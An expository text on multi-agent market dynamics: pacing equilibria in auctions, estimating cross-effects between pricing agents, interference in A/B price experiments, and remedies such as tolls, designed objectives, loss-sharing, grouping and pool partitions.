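An agent running an ad campaign with a budget may enter millions of auctions. Many platforms use pacing to keep the agent from running out of money early. They multiply all of its values by a number between 0 and 1, and lower this multiplier if the agent is spending too fast. After a small cut in the multiplier, the agent loses only the auctions it was barely winning. Its total spending therefore changes smoothly, although each auction still has a winner and losers.

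Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, use this to build an interaction matrix. The entry in row i and column k measures how much agent i's spending changes when agent k raises all its bids by a small percentage. Their condition, "own-spend dominance", is row dominance of this matrix. If it holds wherever an agent exactly exhausts its budget, the pacing equilibrium is unique and best responses converge to it, whether the agents move together or at different times. If it holds for all relevant multipliers, the simple controllers that adjust bids according to recent spending also converge if their steps are small enough.

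In first-price auctions, diagonal dominance always holds. If every agent raises its bids by 1%, the winners stay the same and every payment rises by 1%. Each row of the matrix therefore sums to the agent's spending, which is positive. A rival's higher bids can only take auctions away from the agent, so no cross-effect is positive. The own-effect therefore exceeds the sum of the absolute cross-effects by the agent's spending.

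In second-price auctions, a rival that raises its bids takes some auctions from an agent, which reduces the agent's spending, and makes the auctions the agent still wins more expensive. If an agent wins every auction by a wide margin, dominance fails completely, because raising its own bids slightly changes nothing (its own-effect is zero), while its rivals' bids determine everything it pays. In general, dominance holds for an agent if price increases not offset by lost auctions account for less than half of its spending.

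Afiouni and Kroer calculate both effects for a model in which values vary randomly between auctions and each agent's chance of winning follows a logit formula. With moderate variation (a dispersion parameter of 0.5) and one type of ad slot, their formulas give these row ratios:

| Share of auctions the agent wins | Effect of rivals' higher bids on its spending | Row ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Falls | 0.50 |
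| 50% | Falls | 0.17 |
| 61.8% | None | 0 |
| 80% | Rises | 0.55 |
| 86.6% | Rises | 1 |
| 95% | Rises | 2.65 |

Dominance therefore fails only for an agent that wins more than 86.6% of the auctions. An agent stays below this limit if it has one rival whose bids average at least half as much as its own. Three rivals are enough if their bids average a quarter as much, and sixteen are enough if they average a tenth. The rivals' bids must reach these fractions of the agent's bids even when the agent bids its full value and pacing has lowered the rivals' bids as far as possible.

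Adding agents does no harm in this model. The row ratio approaches 0.5 as the number of comparable rivals increases, whereas in a common pool it grows with every new agent. The danger comes from an advertiser that dominates a niche and pays prices set by much weaker competitors.

The restored matrix plays the role that the marginal-payoff matrix plays in the pricing game, and row dominance again guarantees a unique equilibrium and convergence. It gives no new floor on efficiency, because the bound for pricing games also requires column dominance and uses a revenue formula that has no counterpart in auctions. The best efficiency guarantee we have is still the general floor of 1/2.

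In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026), Afiouni and Kroer prove that floor for a broad class of mechanisms where agents pay what they bid. They also note that a pacing equilibrium in a first-price auction is not a Nash equilibrium, since an agent could profit by shading its bids more cleverly. Agents therefore have a reason to stop using simple pacing in first-price auctions, even though dominance is automatic there.

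Liquid welfare is also a lenient measure for agents with budgets, because it counts each agent's value only up to its budget. An agent that spends its whole budget without bidding above its values has won items worth at least that much, so it already contributes the maximum. If all agents do this, the efficiency ratio is 1, even if a different allocation would give each of them ten times the value.

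The smooth model is also an approximation. With any finite number of auctions, a small enough change in bids changes no winners, so every own-effect is zero and dominance fails. Afiouni and Kroer show that best responses still come close to an equilibrium if the market resembles a smooth one that satisfies their condition. But their general bound on the error shrinks slowly as the number of auctions grows. For ten agents and a million randomly drawn auctions, it guarantees only that, with 95% probability, average spending per auction differs from the smooth model's prediction by at most about a tenth of the highest possible item value. An error of that size may be more than an agent's entire budget per auction.

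The thresholds above come from this model, not from auction records. Afiouni and Kroer suggest that platforms could estimate the two effects from the two highest bids in each auction and the gap between them, but leave this to future work. Their results also cover only budgets, not return targets. The agents that wasted half of the welfare in the earlier example had return targets, and chaos can occur with such agents.

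## Measuring the coupling between deployed agents and reducing it

The case for leaving agents alone assumes that cross-effects are small relative to own-effects. The cross-effects were given in the examples so far, but for deployed agents somebody has to estimate them. With 100 products, the coupling parameter μ depends only on the 100 own-effects, 100 row sums and 100 column sums. Chen and colleagues point out that a firm can therefore check their condition without estimating the full matrix, at least when its products are substitutes.

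### Shifting one agent, then all the others

Raising agent i's price slightly while keeping all other prices fixed gives an estimate of column i. The change in agent i's own sales is its own-effect, and the changes in the other agents' sales add up to its column sum. Raising all the other prices by the same amount while keeping agent i's price fixed gives an estimate of row i from the change in agent i's sales.

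Both the row and column tests are necessary. In the earlier example of a market with a well-known brand and two smaller sellers, all three row ratios are below 1, so an analyst who tested only the rows would miss the brand's column ratio of 1.6.

One joint shift can replace all the row experiments. If every price rises by 1, each agent's sales change by its row sum minus the size of its own-effect. The column experiments have already measured the own-effect, so the row sum can be calculated. A hundred agents therefore need 101 experiments, one for each column plus the joint shift.

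The other agents must not react during a test, so the experimenter has to freeze their prices or finish before they update. In the first two-agent example, suppose agent 1 raises its price by 1 and agent 2 best-responds by raising its own by 0.25. Agent 1 then loses 0.875 sales instead of 1, and agent 2 gains 0.25 instead of 0.5. The column ratio appears to be 0.29, which gives an efficiency floor of 0.97 instead of the correct 0.89.

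### Effects that cancel

The ratios in μ add up the absolute values of the effects, but a joint shift measures their signed sum. Suppose agent 1's demand rises by 0.5 when agent 2 raises its price by 1, and falls by 0.5 when agent 3 does the same. Raising both prices by 1 leaves agent 1's sales unchanged, so its row ratio appears to be 0 when it is 1. If we already know that agent 3 sells a complement, we can lower its price while raising agent 2's, so that the two effects add up.

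*Inward and Outward Spillover Effects of One Unit's Treatment on Network Neighbors* (Fang, Airoldi and Forastiere, 2025) defines similar quantities for experiments on networks. The outward spillover effect is the average effect of treating one unit on its neighbours' outcomes, and corresponds to a column. The inward effect is the average effect on a unit's outcome of treating one of its neighbours, and corresponds to a row. Because both are averages, they can hide strong coupling even when all the effects have the same sign. In the earlier market where a leader influences eight followers with strength 0.5, both averages are 0.5, while the leader's column ratio is 4.

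Estimating every cross-effect separately keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it can overstate the coupling. Suppose 100 agents have own-effects of −1 and no effect on one another, and we estimate each cross-effect with a standard error of 0.01. Noise alone gives the estimates an average absolute size of about 0.008. The 99 absolute values in each row then add up to about 0.79, so independent agents would look tightly coupled. In a plain sum, most of the errors cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.1.

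Assumptions about the matrix can reduce the noise. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) describes a 2015 result by Li and co-authors that when the matrix is sparse, meaning most products affect few others, the number of price experiments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of products. *Estimating Price Elasticity Matrices* (2026) assumes instead that the cross-effects follow a few common patterns, such as products competing mainly within their category. Sparsity is a risky assumption for estimating μ, because a sparse model tends to set small effects to zero, and a hundred effects of 0.005 add up to a ratio of 0.5.

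### How far an estimate can be trusted

Firms often estimate demand from past sales, and the result depends on the model they fit. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) compares plain logit with an inattention model, in which gathering information about products takes effort. None of the cross-price effects is negative under logit, but 97.7% are under the inattention model, possibly because a higher price makes customers less willing to look into any of the products. For every 100 customers that a product loses, the other products gain about 6 under logit and lose about 39 under the inattention model. A firm would therefore conclude that coordination means slightly higher prices if it used logit, and lower prices if it used the inattention model.

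Estimates of the coupling also hold only near the prices used to make them. In the two-product logit market, the coupling is 0.89 at the equilibrium prices and 0.57 at the joint optimum. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) fits a demand model whose cross-effects can vary with prices and season, and can differ by direction. Such a model helps within the range of past prices but gives little assurance outside it.

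Changing the set of agents can also change μ and the guarantee. If a seventh seller joins six identical ones with cross-effects of 0.1, μ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the guarantee falls from 0.89 to 0.82.

Observing how agents behave cannot replace these measurements. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) proposes a coupling score for language-model agents, based on how far their outputs drift from a uniform distribution. The paper discusses the objection that agents could drift separately, and describes a test of whether the score rises when the agents can communicate more. Even a score that passed this test would measure influence on behaviour, while μ concerns influence on outcomes such as sales.

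Errors matter most when coupling is strong:

| Estimate of μ | Guarantee at the lower end | Guarantee at the estimate | Guarantee at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 ± 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Only the last column is safe to rely on. Halving the error at 0.9 still leaves a wider range of guarantees than at 0.6.

Noise also tends to inflate the estimate of μ, because μ is the largest of many ratios, and so tends to make the estimated guarantee too cautious. Suppose 100 agents all have row and column ratios of 0.5, and we estimate each ratio with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of the 200 estimates will typically be about 0.64, which lowers the estimated guarantee from 0.89 to 0.78.

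### Experiments on agents that affect one another

Firms usually test a price change with an A/B test, which raises the price of some products and compares them with the rest. The comparison is misleading if the higher prices also affect the rest, a problem statisticians call interference. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) show in *Price Experimentation and Interference* that the estimated effect on profit can have the wrong sign.

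In the first two-agent example, a small rise in both prices from equilibrium increases each agent's revenue at a rate of 3.33. If a test raises only agent 1's price, agent 1's revenue hardly changes, but agent 2's increases at a rate of 3.33. Subtracting agent 2's change from agent 1's gives −3.33, which is the true effect with its sign reversed, so a firm that trusted this estimate would cut its prices.

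Such errors are plausible in practice. Johari and colleagues applied their model to published estimates for Airbnb in major American cities and found that tests that randomise listings were susceptible to these errors in every market. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports experiments run on Airbnb, in which interference accounted for at least 32.6% of an estimated effect.

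The bias equals the cross-effects between the two groups, and these cross-effects are what we want to measure. Johari and colleagues can also remove the bias if each group contains half of the products, because the groups then affect each other equally. In the example, adding the two agents' changes in revenue (0 and 3.33) gives the right answer, instead of subtracting one from the other. The analysis by Johari and colleagues covers small price changes and products that look alike.

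Other designs try to prevent the bias:

- **Cluster randomisation** gives the same price change to whole groups of products that compete mainly with one another. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, warn that a highly connected market may not divide into such groups. The estimates are also noisier. In trials described in *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025), clustering increased the variance by over 30%.

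- **Switchback experiments** change all prices together for some periods and change them back for others. This is the joint shift that measures row sums. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes the design as robust to several kinds of interference but sensitive to market-wide shocks. It works poorly if outcomes take days to appear, as *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) points out, or if customers learn to expect the changes. Agents that keep learning between periods would cause similar problems.

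- **Multiple randomisation** varies buyers and sellers at once, so that each buyer sees the change only at some sellers. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) explains that a single experiment can then estimate both the effect of a change and the size of the spillovers. For prices, this means charging buyers different amounts for the same item. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) notes that European law tightly regulates such differences, and that the delivery company Instacart said in December 2025 that it would end its item price tests after public scrutiny.

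If agents affect one another only through a market price, measuring every pair is unnecessary. Munro and colleagues add small random changes to the prices that participants face and use the responses to estimate indirect effects. The same method would suit a shared pool of computing capacity, where agents affect one another only through total use. Measuring how much one extra unit of use lowers the value of a unit would give all the cross-effects at once.

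### Adding the ignored effects to each objective

If the coupling turns out to be too strong, the most direct remedy is to give each agent a reason to consider its effects on the others. In the linear pricing game, agent i would maximise

pᵢDᵢ + w × pᵢ × (sum of bⱼᵢpⱼ over j ≠ i),

where w is the weight on the effects it used to ignore. With w = 1, the slope of this objective in pᵢ is

aᵢ + 2bᵢᵢpᵢ + (sum of (bᵢⱼ + bⱼᵢ)pⱼ over j ≠ i),

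which is also the slope of total revenue. For μ below 1, these slopes are all zero only at the joint optimum, so the joint optimum becomes the game's only equilibrium. Simultaneous best responses still converge, but more slowly. Each round multiplies the largest gap by at most μ, compared with μ/2 before.

In the two-agent example, both agents charge 10 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5w):

| Weight w | Price | Total revenue |
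|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 96 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 13.33 | 88.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |

Half weight recovers 64% of the lost revenue. In the last two rows, the firm uses full weight but overestimates the cross-effects. An estimate 50% too high eliminates the gain, and one twice the true value leaves both agents with no sales. With half weight, an estimate twice the true value would lead to the joint optimum, so half weight is a sensible choice when the estimates are poor.

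Each agent needs its column of the interaction matrix and the other agents' prices. The firm could instead use total revenue as every agent's reward, which requires no estimates. But if the agents' sales fluctuate independently, the total for 100 agents is ten times as noisy as one agent's revenue, so an agent would need about 100 times as much data to detect the same effect.

This correction raises the sellers' revenue at the buyers' expense when the products are substitutes. It may also be unlawful between rival sellers, because it amounts to joint pricing.

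### Objectives for agents that choose between options

When agents choose between options such as servers, the same correction is a toll that charges each agent for the delay it causes the others. These marginal-cost tolls lead to the optimum when each agent is too small to noticeably affect congestion, as *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) explains. With larger agents, the tolls can make the worst case worse.

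Suppose the cost of using server A or B is the number of agents on it. Agent 1 is near A and agent 2 is near B, and each can reach the other server over a slow link that costs an extra 2. If both use the nearby server, the total cost is 2. If both use the distant one, each has a cost of 3, for a total of 6. Without tolls, agent 1 would leave this second outcome, since sharing A with agent 2 would cost it only 2. But its arrival would raise agent 2's cost by 1. With a toll of 1 for this, agent 1 no longer gains by moving, and neither does agent 2. The toll has created an equilibrium with an efficiency ratio of 1/3. (Tolls don't count toward the total cost.)

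Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that 1/3 is the worst possible ratio with these tolls and linear costs. Here are their results as efficiency ratios:

| Toll | Linear costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.104 |
| Marginal cost | 0.333 | 0.077 |
| Best fixed toll based on each resource's own costs | 0.465 | 0.188 |
| Best toll based on each resource's own costs and current use | 0.497 | 0.196 |
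| Tolls based on the whole network | 0.500 | 0.200 |

Well-designed tolls therefore need very little information, and knowing the whole network hardly improves the guarantee.

A designer who controls the agents can choose their objectives directly. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that each choose a set of resources, where the value of a resource depends on how many agents choose it. They find that the guarantee can be much better when the agents' objectives do not reproduce the joint objective.

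Suppose two agents check files for errors, and each file is worth 1 once somebody has checked it. Agent 1 can check file A or file B, while agent 2 can check A or do nothing. If each agent's payoff is the value it adds to the total, they can get stuck with agent 1 on A and agent 2 idle, because agent 2 would add nothing by checking A again and agent 1 would add no more by switching to B. The total is then 1, although 2 is possible. Now suppose each agent instead gets 0.4 when both check the same file. Agent 2 does better by checking A than by staying idle, so it joins agent 1 there. Agent 1 then switches to B for a payoff of 1, which brings the total to 2.

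If the reward for duplicate work is too high, agents will copy one another when there is useful work elsewhere. Paccagnan and colleagues find the best compromise by solving a linear program that has one more variable than there are agents. The designer needs to know how the value of a resource can depend on the number of agents that choose it, but not which options each agent will have.

*Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) proves that suitable agent objectives guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum if each extra agent on a resource never reduces the resource's value and never adds more than the previous agent did. No fast central algorithm can guarantee more for all such problems unless P = NP. Making each agent's objective the value it adds guarantees only half the optimum in a standard version of the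 problem, where vehicles choose targets.

Ordinary smoothness arguments give bounds that are too pessimistic for such objectives, because the agents' payoffs no longer add up to the joint objective. In *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) add the difference between the sum of payoffs and the joint objective to the smoothness inequality, which makes the bound exact for congestion games with tolls.

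All these guarantees assume that agents pursue the objectives they receive. This is easy to ensure for a conventional optimiser but harder for a language model. In experiments, the prices a language model set changed greatly with the wording of its prompt.

### Agents that learn to share

The agents could also work out a correction themselves. In *D3C* (2022), Gemp, McKee and colleagues let each agent decide how much of its own loss, the negative of its payoff, to pass to the others. Each agent starts by keeping all of its own loss. Sharing redistributes the losses without changing their total, and it gives agents a stake in one another's results.

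In the pricing example, suppose each agent passes a third of its revenue to the other. Each then gives the other's revenue half the weight of its own, so both charge 8 and total revenue is 96, as in the half-weight case. If each passes on half, they reach the joint optimum.

To decide how much to share, each agent estimates a local price of anarchy, which covers only outcomes within one small learning step of the current one. Under the resulting rule, the agent keeps the current sharing arrangement while losses are falling and changes it otherwise. An agent that can observe only its losses tries a random change for a while and moves in the opposite direction if its losses rise. In tests that included a prisoner's dilemma and a road network, this method improved results for each agent and for the group.

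The agents need to share truthful results, but selfish agents have a reason not to cooperate. If agent 2 passes on a third of its revenue and agent 1 passes on nothing, agent 1 gets 60.1 and agent 2 gets 31.0. Each would get 48 if both shared and 44.4 if neither did. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out any mechanism that is always efficient, balances its budget, attracts voluntary participants and gives them no reason to deviate. Of these four properties, D3C guarantees only the balanced budget.

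The method also ran into the problem that a price of anarchy, being a ratio, breaks down when losses can be negative. D3C therefore uses a learning rule based on differences. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues examined the same problem in a 2026 paper on shifted payoffs. Recent experiments with language-model agents, such as those on pricing and road choice, have mostly changed the agents' prompts or information, not their rewards.

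### One optimiser for several agents

A firm can put strongly coupled products under one agent, which avoids having to estimate every externality or rely on agents to share. Suppose four products form two pairs, with a cross-effect of 0.5 within each pair and 0.05 between products in different pairs. All own-effects are −1 and all intercepts are 10. Four separate agents achieve 81.6% of the optimal revenue, while two agents that each manage one pair achieve 98.8%.

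The firm has to know which products belong together. If it groups each product with one from the other pair, the ratio rises only to 83.4%.

Grouping can reduce total revenue when some products are complements. Suppose two brands of ink compete with a cross-effect of 0.5, and both are complements to a printer, with cross-effects of −0.3 in each direction. The intercepts are 10 for each ink and 20 for the printer. Three separate agents earn 121.7 out of a possible 125. If one optimiser manages both inks, it raises their price from 4.96 to 7.69, which reduces printer sales, and total revenue falls to 118.3. With separate agents, raising one ink's price would benefit the other ink and harm the printer by almost the same amount, and the ink agent's objective includes neither effect. The merged optimiser's objective includes the benefit to the other ink but not the harm to the printer, so it sets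 the ink prices too high.

The efficiency guarantees for grouped products cover only symmetric substitutes, and a shared optimiser for rival sellers would again amount to joint pricing.

### Quotas and partitions

The operator of shared computing capacity can limit the cross-effects directly with quotas. In the common pool with ten identical agents, the equilibrium achieves 33% of the optimum. A quota of b/20 per agent limits total use to b/2, the amount the planner would choose.

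To set this quota, the operator must know b, the value of a unit in an empty pool. Equal quotas also do badly when agents differ. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 8, quotas of 2.5 each give the correct total use but yield a total value of only 20 out of a possible 25, the same as with no quotas.

Partitions need less information. If the operator splits the pool into ten equal parts and gives each agent one, all cross-effects disappear. Each agent then bears all the crowding it causes, so it chooses the optimal amount without a quota. A partial split also helps, with two pools of five agents each achieving 56% of the optimum.

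The disadvantage of dividing a pool is that nobody can use an idle agent's part. With only one active agent, a shared pool yields ten times as much as one divided into ten parts. With five active agents, sharing is still slightly better, and dividing the pool is better only if at least six of the ten are active. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in marketplaces, where isolated submarkets reduce interference but leave participants with fewer possible matches. An operator should therefore check how often agents are busy at the same time before dividing a cluster.
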